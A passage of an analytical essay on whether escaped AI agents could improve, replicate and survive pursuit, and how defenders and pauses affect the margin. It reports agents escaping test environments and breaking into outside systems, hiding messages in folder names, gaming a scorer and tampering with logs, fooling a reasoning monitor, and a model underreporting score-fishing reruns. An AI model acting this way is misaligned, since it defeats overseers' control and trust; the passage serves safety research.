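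Suppose research speed is proportional to computing power raised to the power *λ*. Economists usually take *λ* to be 1 or less because researchers duplicate each other's work. A lineage with a thousandth of the leader's chips would then fall behind. If *λ* is 1, it needs a thousand months, or 83 years, to make an improvement that takes the leader one month. If *λ* is 0.5, it needs about 2.6 years.

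This comparison assumes that the next improvement is equally hard for both systems, which seems reasonable for an AI that has just escaped. The equation with *p* below 1 is more favorable to a small system because it assumes that the system still has easy discoveries to make. A copy of a top model has few left, because its developer has already made most of them.

Some discoveries also work much better for those with more chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that training efficiency had improved by a factor of tens of thousands for the largest model builders, while small builders' gains were closer to those from better hardware. It also suggests that the most important improvements can look modest in small tests, so a lineage might discover one without recognizing its importance. Cunningham and colleagues report the paper's yearly efficiency gains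 for the main stage of training as about 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, which compound over five years to about 7.6-fold and 98-fold.

These figures are relevant to how well an escaped model could build a successor, but not to how capable the model is when it escapes.

### Whether computing power limits an explosion

The leader's advantage grows if *p* is above 1, and several economists have tried to find out whether it is. They usually ask whether AI could keep speeding up AI progress without more chips or people. This runaway progress is called a software intelligence explosion.

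Cunningham and colleagues use almost the same condition as the equation above. They call *p* the total elasticity, meaning the percentage by which progress speeds up when the existing technology improves by 1 percent. To estimate it, they multiply three quantities that together must exceed 1:

return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

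They estimate the return to research at about 1, because training efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled every year. The last quantity is about 6.5 when they measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI tests. The middle quantity must then be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

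Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9 percent per point. Anthropic engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, and models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was about zero. A fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. The researchers think the engineers were probably too optimistic, but they also expect the benefit per point to be rising. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

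*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress and reaches a less settled answer. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work each chip does. Both have to improve quickly, because unlimited AI labor is little use if people still have to do an essential step, and an AI that can do every step achieves little if there are too few copies of it. Each kind of progress needs a return above 1, meaning that doubling the total research ever done must more than double what that kind of progress contributes. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, both with wide uncertainty. An intelligence explosion happened in 49 percent of the simulations.

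That 49 percent depends heavily on how fast efficiency has been improving. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. The model also leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training, so the true chance is lower if those chips are scarce.

People count for a surprising amount in Tadepalli's model. However many chips a project has, its research can't exceed

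*L*·(1 − *α*)^(−1/(1−*σ*))

where *L* is the number of human researchers, *α* is the share of tasks AI can do, and *σ* is how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. With Tadepalli's *σ* of 0.61 and AI able to do 90 percent of the tasks, the ceiling is about 370 times the human workforce. A company with 1,000 researchers could therefore do the work of 370,000. A lineage with one human accomplice couldn't get past 370, and a lineage with none would make no progress at all. That last result takes the model too literally, since an AI could presumably do the remaining tasks badly instead of not doing them. But a lineage would suffer more than a company from any research skill that AI still lacks.

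The most common reason to doubt an explosion is that experiments need chips, however clever the researchers are. Tom Davidson examined this in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A standard formula from economics combines computing power *C* and thinking *T*:

research output = (½·*C*^*ρ* + ½·*T*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

A negative *ρ* means that even a large amount of one input can't fully replace the other. If *ρ* is −0.2 and thinking grows without limit, the second term disappears and output levels off at 2⁵, or 32, times *C*. Davidson's note likewise derives from the formula that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress only about 30 times.

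A lineage with a thousandth of the leader's chips could do research at only 3 percent of the leader's present pace, even if it could think without limit.

The formula can't be right from every starting point, though. For a company with today's chips and one slow researcher, it would allow at most about 30 times that person's pace, which real AI companies have surely passed. The limit of 30 assumes that companies today happen to have about the right mix of chips and people.

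A gentler version makes research output proportional to *C*^(2/3)·*T*^(1/3), so that extra thinking always helps a little. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, show that this reduces the effective return to research about threefold, because software improvements add to thinking but not to chips. Their growth figures imply a return of slightly under 1 before this reduction and about a third after it. That would rule out an explosion until AI companies got more chips.

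Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure directly whether researchers' work can replace chips. They collected figures on staff, wages and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and looked at how the companies responded as chips got cheaper relative to researchers. If a company can easily replace researchers with chips, it should buy far more chips per researcher as their relative price falls.

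Whitfill and Wu estimated a substitution figure of 2.58 between researchers and computing power, where anything above 1 means that the two replace each other easily. But models also grew, so an experiment close to the size of a top model became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, the figure fell to about zero, which means that more researchers are useless without more experiments. An intelligence explosion is plausible under the first estimate and very unlikely under the second. The data can't settle which is right, because there are only 27 yearly observations and they involve a good deal of guesswork about research computing.

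*AI 2027* still predicts an intelligence explosion. Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, gives the team's reasons in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. The team thinks smarter researchers would waste less computing power, and that faster thinking would also help, even without greater intelligence. When the team asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers but no additional chips, most answered "somewhat faster". The team expects these small gains to compound until AI reaches superintelligence in about a year.

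If they are right, thinking can replace chips to a useful extent. That helps a lineage, but it also helps the leader, which has far more AI researchers to do the thinking. A lineage would benefit most if computing power hardly mattered and large research programs gained little from their size. The brain-like AI that Steven Byrnes expects might fit that description, but none of these models of current AI do.

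### How good AI is at research now

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research organization Epoch AI tested whether AI could invent a training method without help. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access to improve on a strong existing way of refining a trained model. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-invented method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen this method.

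GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15 percent after accounting for how much it slowed training. The model seems to have achieved even that by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned them only in passing in its report. Epoch's staff could check the work and discard the false gains, but a lineage has nobody to do that and might replace itself with a version that scored better only by chance.

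At $2.50 an hour, 3,000 hours of GPU time costs $7,500, which a lineage could plausibly steal or earn. Its difficulty would be coming up with an idea worth testing, rather than paying for the test. However, the experiment covers only one invention, and newer models may do better on others.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for AI researchers, from a benchmark that tests how well a model chooses and interprets experiments. The benchmark has eight research problems, such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The tested model proposed experiments, and a separate AI, the same one every time, wrote the code and ran them. Each attempt could use one H100, a powerful AI chip, for 40 hours. For comparison, 24 human experts worked with the same coding AI and limits, with at least two on every problem.

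Claude Opus 5.5 did best and was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, so it could typically match a score that took a person 40 hours of chip time in about 17 hours. Its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

These experiments would all fit on a machine that a lineage could rent. They also ran one after another, and a lineage with a single chip can run a single experiment as fast as anyone. The leader's advantage is that it can run thousands at once. So on small problems that are best solved by running experiments in sequence, a lineage would fall behind more slowly than its share of the world's chips suggests.

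Other results make the test less alarming. The quality of the final solutions, as opposed to how quickly models reached them, doubled only every 14.6 months. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI classify 540 of the models' solutions by originality, and it found none with a truly new component. Most of the better ones combined published ideas. Human experts didn't produce any truly new components either, which suggests that the problems didn't require much invention. Models also did about half as well when they had to work out for themselves how to measure success, although that comparison used only four problems.

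Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, the group that published *AI 2027*. This raised the model's probability of an explosion driven by research judgment alone from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that progress on one-chip problems carries over to research that uses thousands of chips. If it carries over, the companies with thousands of chips will be the first to benefit.

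The two tests are compatible because AI had become very good at improving something with a clear score, but was much less good at coming up with a new method and proving that it worked. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which describes another set of trials, also identifies creativity and judgment as the main weaknesses. Those weaknesses may not last. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

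### Catching up without doing the research

A lineage can use discoveries from published papers instead of making its own, although even this may be hard. When Epoch AI ran its test on newer models that had probably seen the paper on the human method, the models still fell short of the original result. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build the method and gave up after several experiments went badly.

Downloading a finished model is much easier. Open-weight models, which anyone can copy and run, are fairly close behind the best private ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches each leading open model with the first private model that got the same score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The lag peaked at almost 10 months in December 2024 and had shrunk to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026.

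Open models may lag further behind than public benchmarks indicate, because developers can train their models to do well on those benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on the public ones but 8 to 10 months on those with secret questions. Both comparisons also leave out unreleased models that companies use internally.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. The newsletter Interconnects called it the closest an open model had come to the frontier since DeepSeek R1 in early 2025, and noted that Moonshot had far fewer resources than OpenAI or Anthropic. By November its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was one of the two highest-scoring models in Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, a comparison of open-weight models. Moonshot's example shows that a smaller follower can keep up, at least when it is a company that can openly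 hire people and buy chips.

These lags are small compared with the difference in hardware. Cunningham and colleagues report that each year algorithms become about three times as efficient and training runs use four to five times more computing power, for a combined improvement of about 13-fold. At that rate, a three-month lag is about a 2-fold gap and a nine-month lag about a 7-fold gap. An old lineage that keeps downloading new models could therefore stay within a factor of ten in software while having a thousand or a million times fewer chips.

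Pilz and colleagues point out that when AI models compete head to head, as in trading, the best one may win most of the money even if it is only slightly better. A lineage using a slightly older model might therefore earn less than its skill would suggest.

Open models' lag behind the leaders would matter far more during an intelligence explosion. If the leaders' progress became ten times faster and open models stayed three months behind, the twofold gap would become about 600-fold. Alexander expects something like this, and thinks governments might also press companies to stop releasing models once AI becomes good at hacking. A lineage that depended on downloading open models would then fall behind, as would everyone else who used them.

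Stealing the weights of a newer private model would immediately close the software gap. It wouldn't add any chips, and the gap would reopen as soon as the developer trained the next model, so the lineage would have to keep stealing newer weights.

The leader might also stop improving. In the hedge fund example, an employee earning 10 percent a year would catch the fund in 97 years instead of 198 if the fund earned nothing. A lineage that doubled every year would catch a leader 1,000 times larger in 10 years if the leader had paused its AI development.

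Finally, if some route to catastrophe takes a fixed amount of skill and equipment, the lineage doesn't need parity, and the gap between the two sides can be misleading. In the case where *p* is 1.1 and the leader starts 1,000 times larger, if the threshold for catastrophe stays at ten times the lineage's starting size, the equation for self-improvement has the lineage reaching it after about four years, even though the leader is by then about 20,000 times larger than the lineage.

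## Whether escaped agents can survive and multiply under pursuit

A lineage that needs four years to reach the catastrophic threshold must survive that long. If defenders had a 50 percent chance each year of finding and deleting every copy, it would survive four years about 6 percent of the time, compared with about 66 percent if they had a 10 percent chance. Survival is a separate question from how fast the lineage gains skill, since defenders could delete every copy even while its training was going well.

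### A minimum number of agents

Some animals do better in groups. In 1932 the ecologists Allee and Bowen found that goldfish kept together survived longer than goldfish kept alone. A species that depends heavily enough on cooperation has a critical population size, below which it dies out and above which it grows. Ecologists call this the strong Allee effect. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, apply the idea to AI agents that break into computers and use them to run more agents.

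They start with agents that work alone. In each round, every agent tries to add more agents and succeeds with probability *q*. A success adds *κ* agents on average. During the same round a fraction *μ* of the existing agents disappears, because defenders shut them down or they run out of computing budget. If a round lasts a time *τ*, the number of agents *N* changes according to

*τ*·d*N*/d*t* = *N*·(*κ*·*q* − *μ*)

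The population grows if *κ*·*q* is larger than *μ* and shrinks if it is smaller. Whether it grows or shrinks does not depend on its size, because gains and losses are both proportional to the number of agents.

Now suppose the agents make one joint attempt per round and share what they learn. If it succeeds, every member can use the opening, so the population gains *κ*·*N* agents. The chance of success, *p*(*N*), now rises with the number of agents:

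*τ*·d*N*/d*t* = *N*·(*κ*·*p*(*N*) − *μ*)

To find *p*(*N*), Crawley and Tanaka treat a break-in as a search through branching possibilities. Each further step multiplies the number of paths, so a group needs many more agents to search slightly deeper. This gives

*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)·(*N*/*N*₀)^(−*β*)

where *p*₀ is the success rate of a test group of *N*₀ agents. The collaboration gain, *β*, measures how much extra agents help: doubling the group multiplies its chance of failure by 2^(−*β*). The population holds steady when *κ*·*p*(*N*) equals *μ*, and solving for *N* gives the critical population:

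critical population = *N*₀·((1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *μ*/*κ*))^(1/*β*)

In their example, 16 agents succeed in 10 percent of rounds, *μ*/*κ* is 0.2 and *β* is 0.035. If we also assume a success doubles the population (*κ* = 1), then 16 agents gain an average of 10 percent a round and lose 20 percent, so they die out. Doubling the group cuts its chance of failure by only about 2.4 percent. Even so, 463 agents would succeed in 20 percent of rounds, just enough to replace their losses, and 10,000 would grow by about 8 percent a round. A developer that tested only 16 agents would wrongly conclude that the model couldn't sustain a population.

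The table varies the example to show the effect of better defense and more capable agents.

| Case | Success rate of 16 agents | Lost each round | Critical population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10% | 20% | 463 |
| Defenders find more agents | 10% | 25% | 2,900 |
| Defenders find many more | 10% | 30% | 21,000 |
| Hardened targets | 5% | 20% | 2,200 |
| More capable agents | 15% | 20% | 90 |
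| More capable agents, and defenders find more | 15% | 25% | 570 |

Better pursuit and better hardening both raise the critical population, while more capable agents lower it. In the last row, the defensive improvements and the gain in agent capability nearly cancel, much as a fresh escape's margin stays the same when models and defenses improve together.

The example's numbers are useless as forecasts because the critical population is extremely sensitive to *β*. Crawley and Tanaka estimated *β* from OpenAI's published results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws, and got values from 0.025 to 0.069. With the rest of the example unchanged, the critical population could be anywhere from about 90 to 1,800. The agents in the test also didn't have to set up more agents.

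Coordination may fail in larger groups too. If agents duplicate some of each other's work, the critical population in the example rises from 463 to about 1,700. If they also interfere with each other badly enough, a population grows only when it has between about 760 and 2,600 agents, so it would settle at the upper figure instead of continuing to grow. The basic equation also favors the agents by assuming that computers never run short and that a large population is no easier to find than a small one.

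The theory still gives a good reason to pursue a lineage early. If the critical population were 463, cutting a lineage from 800 agents to 400 would probably cause the rest to die out. The theory also gives a reason to worry about escapes by large groups. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a famous mathematics problem. A group that large might start above the critical population, as a single escaped agent probably would not, but it would first need somewhere outside to run. Crawley and Tanaka recommend that developers increase the number of agents gradually and measure how hacking ability changes as the number grows.

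### Experiments on self-replication

An escaped agent must be able to make a working copy of itself before it can multiply. In 2026, Air and colleagues showed agents copying themselves from server to server, in an experiment with more than 1,000 trials and models from three developers. A trial succeeded if the agent broke into a server and left behind a model that answered requests. The table shows the main results for the first server, excluding trials in which the agent refused the task.

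| Model | Released | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open weights | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open weights | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models installed the larger Qwen model because they couldn't copy their own weights, which stay on their developers' servers. Only the Qwen models replicated themselves. The smaller one runs on a single chip that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent, and in one trial it copied itself across four machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

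Producing a working copy was harder than breaking in. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 runs but produced a working copy in only two. Over the following nine months, models improved mostly by getting better at moving large files and installing software, ordinary technical work that developers want their models to do well. Newer models have come out since, so the rates in the table are probably already too low.

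The test servers had no firewall or intrusion detection. Each had a suitable AI chip, one simple flaw, and login details stored where the agent could find them. The researchers also told the agent which server to attack. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that are powerful enough, reachable and vulnerable.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on that obstacle. Making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. If an attempt takes an hour and defenders find each copy after 10 days, a copy gets 240 attempts. At a 6 percent success rate, it would make about 14 new copies before defenders shut it down. The number of copies would hold steady if each one succeeded only once in 240 attempts, counting time spent looking for targets.

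That assumes an endless supply of suitable servers, which doesn't exist. Ten days may also be an overestimate, because running an AI model keeps expensive chips busy, which their owner is likely to notice. But the calculation suggests that stopping most attacks isn't enough. Defenders also have to find copies quickly or keep AI chips off poorly protected machines.

These experiments test whether agents can replicate when told to, not whether they would try without being told. According to Air and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests, even as success on replication tasks rose from 5 percent to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. Other researchers have seen models try to copy their weights, usually in situations set up to give the models a reason to do so.

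### How long intrusions went unnoticed in 2026

The best evidence on how quickly defenders notice AI agents in real systems comes from accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. According to its technical report, the agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

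OpenAI had missed several chances to stop the agents. In May, agents began leaving notes for each other on an internal software service, and around May 26 an internal team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access. On June 27 an alert led responders to the agents' message board, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. By then an agent had given itself a permanent account on the service, but responders found the account only after the service crashed on July 4. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and resumed testing on July 7. The next day agents reached the internet through another flaw.

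Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an intrusion by an autonomous AI system, which the company detected and analyzed largely with its own AI. This was a real but small success for defensive AI, because the intruders had already taken roughly 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

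OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. According to the programmer Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, that was when OpenAI realized its own agents were responsible.

The news led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment gave it to them. Anthropic later found a fourth case that its first search had missed. Agents from Meta and Google also entered outside systems in 2026.

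| Case | When it happened | Who noticed | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July 9–13 | Hugging Face | Days |
| The same case | July 9–13 | OpenAI, after an internal alert | 10 days |
| Three Anthropic cases | April at the earliest | Anthropic, by searching 141,006 test runs | Up to 3 months |
| Fourth Anthropic case | January | Anthropic, while collecting records for outside investigators | 7 months |

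In the first three cases Anthropic announced, it was able to contact two of the three organizations. Neither had noticed anything, even though Claude hadn't tried to hide. In one case, Claude published a harmful software package on a public site, and the site's automated security removed it after about an hour, but fifteen systems had already run it. Detection therefore took anywhere from about an hour to seven months, depending on whether someone had built a system to look for that kind of activity.

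No copies of the agents are known to have survived any of these cases. OpenAI's agents attacked from the company's own test environment, so OpenAI could stop the test, and Anthropic found no case in which Claude copied itself out. The agents' access did last in some cases, such as the account that OpenAI's agents kept for more than a week.

In one respect, a lineage would be easier to notice than these intrusions, which lasted hours or days, because it has to keep running somewhere. It would also have to cover its own expenses. The model that published the package first tried to buy a phone number so it could open an email account, but every way it tried to get the money failed. It then found a free email service that didn't require a phone number. This is only one attempt by a model that was trying to solve an exercise, but it suggests that even a very good hacker can struggle to get a small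 amount of money.

### If a lineage has already spread worldwide

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined how the United States could respond to a rogue AI that had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. The RAND paper covers only responses that could have global reach and that one country might carry out alone at short notice, so it leaves out more local measures, such as cutting the power to a particular data center.

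The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that it would take about 150 explosions to hit a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse. Buildings would shield many computers, but the power grid might be badly damaged. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

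Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but still very hard. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 undersea cables, and large companies run private links. The United States might be able to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the 12 organizations that run its central servers have their headquarters there. But people need the names more than software does, and a capable AI could use the addresses directly. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the lineage, and defenders would have to hunt down the copies without the internet.

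The remaining option is to release defensive AI, which Vermeer considers more promising but highly speculative. One type, "digital vermin", would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up their processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. It would have to adapt quickly enough to keep the rogue AI from removing it. Ideally it would also have a kill switch, though the rogue AI might find and use it.

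The other type, "hunter/killer AI", would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It would need to hack well, match an adaptable opponent, and stay under human control. Vermeer thinks the last two requirements may conflict, because restrictions that keep the hunter obedient could also make it lose. Its main advantage is that it could use whole data centers, while the rogue AI has to take whatever computers it can get. Vermeer thinks this advantage, which is the stronger-defenders argument again, might make up for the restrictions if capability depends on computing power.

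In Crawley and Tanaka's equation, digital vermin would lower *κ*, the number of agents each success adds, and hunters would raise *μ*, the share lost each round. Either change would raise the critical population. But a lineage that has spread worldwide may already be far above it, so these tools would probably work much better in the first days of an escape. Vermeer concludes that no existing tool is likely to be reliable, and that prevention and advance planning matter more.

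### Working out who is attacking

Pursuit can't begin until somebody knows there is a lineage to pursue. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises RAND ran in 2025 to test how officials might handle this problem. Current and former US officials and policy analysts played the president's national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the scenario, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

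The players wanted different responses depending on the culprit. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They couldn't do both, so wrongly blaming China in the first week might have lost them the partner they needed most.

Participants in the RAND games found some steps that would make sense no matter who was responsible for the attack, including hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that the attacker might have taken over. But many thought the government lacked the means to respond to the attack in the scenario, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible if an AI had spread so widely. These are the opinions of a few dozen people after two-hour games, and RAND wrote the scenario to be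 severe. The opinions are therefore better evidence of what officials would want to know than of whether a real response would fail.

The Hugging Face case went better than the exercise in one way, because the company quickly recognized that the intruder was an AI. But it took four more days for anyone to work out whose AI it was, even though OpenAI had the agents on its own servers and was already in contact with Hugging Face. An escaped lineage might have no owner who could recognize it.

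### Whether pursuit breeds better hiders

Antibiotics kill vulnerable bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Similarly, defenders who find most of a lineage's copies, but not all, could leave the ones that are hardest to find to multiply.

Suppose a lineage has 10,000 copies, of which 100 happen to hide unusually well. Each sweep by defenders removes 90 percent of the ordinary copies and 20 percent of the good hiders. After three sweeps, about 10 ordinary copies and 51 good hiders remain. The defenders have removed more than 99 percent of the lineage, but good hiders now make up 84 percent of the surviving copies, up from 1 percent at the start.

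Whether the survivors recover depends on the critical population. In the original example, where the population loses 20 percent a round, 61 agents are far below the 463 they need. But if better hiding halves their losses, the critical population falls to 16 and they start to grow. A cautious agent also makes fewer attempts to spread. If hiding also halves the number of agents that each success adds, *μ*/*κ* returns to its old value and the critical population to 463. The survivors then die out as before, only more slowly. Selection for hiding is therefore most dangerous when hiding does little to slow the agents' spread.

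For selection to work, copies have to differ in how well they hide, and their descendants have to inherit the difference. Exact copies of a model's weights don't differ the way bacteria do, so a method that finds one copy should find the others. But in the experiments by Air and colleagues, the agents used several ways to transfer the files and set up each new machine differently, and some of those setups would presumably be harder to spot than others. An AI could also change its methods on purpose.

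Nobody has watched a lineage evolve under pursuit, so all the evidence is indirect. The closest case was at OpenAI. After the company removed the agents' access in early July, agents built a new message board within days, putting their messages in folder names instead of readable files. OpenAI had trained some of these agents while the earlier board was in use. They may have learned from it, which would be a form of inheritance, but agents could also have found the folder-name method without selection, by looking for any method that still worked.

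There are also signs that agents conceal their actions, although not to survive. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used the message board between July 7 and 13. They worked together to trick the program that scored their test, and some tried to tamper with its logs. They did this to get a better score, but tampering with logs would be just as useful to an agent trying to avoid deletion.

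By contrast, Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide its actions in any of the four cases. That is somewhat reassuring, but the sample is biased. Investigators can only report the intrusions they find, so the agents that hide best will be missing.

Selection can also begin before an escape. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, so testing may fail to reveal dangerous abilities. If developers retrain or discard every model that misbehaves in a test and release the rest, they may favor models that behave well only when they recognize a test. If such a model escaped, it would already have some practice at avoiding detection.

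Doctors slow resistance by combining drugs, since few bacteria resist several at once. Defenders could also search for copies in several ways, such as checking network traffic, electricity use and customers' payments. If each method independently misses 10 percent of copies, all three together miss 0.1 percent, or 10 copies out of 10,000. This works only if the methods don't share a weakness. When Anthropic tested an AI monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, the monitor missed the case of the harmful software package because the model had argued that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this. Several monitors that read the same reasoning could all make that mistake, but a monitor that checked a record of the agent's actions would be harder to mislead this way.

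## Whether the defenders keep improving and stay trustworthy

The stronger-defenders argument assumes that the AI systems working for people will keep improving and will keep doing what their operators ask. Either assumption could fail. Governments might stop AI development, perhaps for good reasons, and leave the defenders at their present level. Or development might continue and produce extremely capable AI that nobody should rely on to hunt an escaped system, especially one from the same training process.

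### Every better defender is a better escapee

As the Firefox repairs suggested, a model that finds flaws faster is also more dangerous if it gets out, so training better defenders doesn't by itself widen the margin of fresh escapes. Timing makes this somewhat worse, because a new model can escape as soon as it can act, even while its developer is still testing it, but the defensive benefits arrive only after people have installed the repairs. Suppose the threshold is 100 and the best model scores 10, so the margin is 10. When a successor scores 20, the margin falls to 5, and it returns to 10 only once defenses catch up and raise the threshold to 200. Developers can shorten this period by giving defenders early access, but if new models arrive faster than people can install repairs, the margin never fully recovers.

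If a rogue AI is already at large, a halt on making better models applies to everyone except that AI. The AI researcher David Krueger makes this point in an online comment, arguing that people can't stop such an AI from improving itself or taking over unless they track down or contain all of its copies.

### An exercise in Washington

Krueger took part in a scenario exercise in Washington, based on *AI 2027*, in which this went badly. The players included well-known AI thinkers and senior government figures, some of them retired. An AI in the game conspicuously went rogue, which gave the players a very clear warning, and they responded by shutting down AI internationally, unplugging all the servers.

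This took them a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. At the end, the players largely agreed that they had lost. They expected the hidden AI to outmaneuver everyone else and gain power through hacking, manipulation or something nobody had thought of. Krueger thinks it hurt that they had also unplugged every AI that might have been able to compete with it.

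The result is only the players' opinion of what would have happened next. It also depends on how capable the hidden AI was. The players faced a superintelligence, which may have been close to the catastrophic threshold when it escaped. A shutdown would be much less risky against a lineage that needed ten years to become dangerous. Still, real governments could easily repeat the players' mistake of moving too slowly to keep the AI from getting out and then giving up their best means of finding it.

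Krueger asks whether people have to race to hand power to other AIs if only those AIs can beat a rogue superintelligence, and whether they then have to keep racing forever in case another rogue superintelligence is hiding. Like Wei Dai, he suspects that AIs limited to simple, predictable orders might lose to an opponent that acts at superhuman speed.

### What a pause would do to the margin

As a middle option between racing and unplugging everything, the players could stop developing new AI and keep the existing defenders running. The table compares the three policies after three years, using invented numbers. At the start, the threshold is 100, and the best model and an escaped lineage both score 10.

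- If development continues, the threshold and the best model both double every year. The lineage grows by 50 percent a year, mostly by copying new public models.
- If development stops but defenders keep working, they go on repairing software and preparing for disasters, so the threshold rises by 30 percent a year. The lineage has nothing new to copy and grows by 20 percent a year.
- If people shut down all AI, the threshold falls by half and stays there, while the lineage grows by 20 percent a year.

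| Policy | Threshold | Old lineage | Old lineage's margin | Fresh escape's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development continues | 800 | 34 | 24 | 10 |
| Development stops, defenders keep working | 220 | 17 | 13 | 22 |
| All AI shut down | 50 | 17 | 3 | No fresh escapes while the shutdown holds |

Continued development protects best against the old lineage, but stopping development while the defenders keep working protects better against fresh escapes, because the best model stops improving while the world keeps getting harder to attack. So even if you accept the whole stronger-defenders argument, continuing development indefinitely isn't obviously the safest policy. It depends on whether old lineages or fresh escapes are the bigger danger.

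The middle policy works only while hardening outpaces whatever is in hiding. If the hidden lineage could grow by 50 percent a year with nothing to copy, the margin would fall to 6.5 after three years and keep falling. People might not notice, since they wouldn't know how fast the lineage was improving.

The bottom row may be too pessimistic. A lineage can't use a switched-off data center either, and defenses already installed, such as patches on servers, keep working without AI. This is a good reason to harden targets before any shutdown. Backup power and food stocks would also help, because governments will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know people can survive it.

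A pause also has to be monitored, or some developers will cheat. To check whether anybody is secretly training a large model, inspectors would need to know who has the chips and roughly what the chips are doing. The same information would help them find a lineage, but it would help less if the lineage is spread over ordinary computers and isn't training anything.

Krueger wants governments to prevent the problem by agreeing to enforceable international limits on AI capabilities and development. If nobody builds an AI that could threaten humanity, none can escape. Kokotajlo also favors international coordination, and thinks one way of doing it is reasonably likely to work even if offense generally beats defense. One of his readers, Noah Weinberger, was much less hopeful about a binding treaty, because the United States and China can each veto any UN Security Council resolution. He acknowledged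 that the two countries could in theory make their own agreement.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. It used the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, while smaller ones continued. This partial pause is fairly close to the middle policy, although it was brief and didn't bind OpenAI's competitors.

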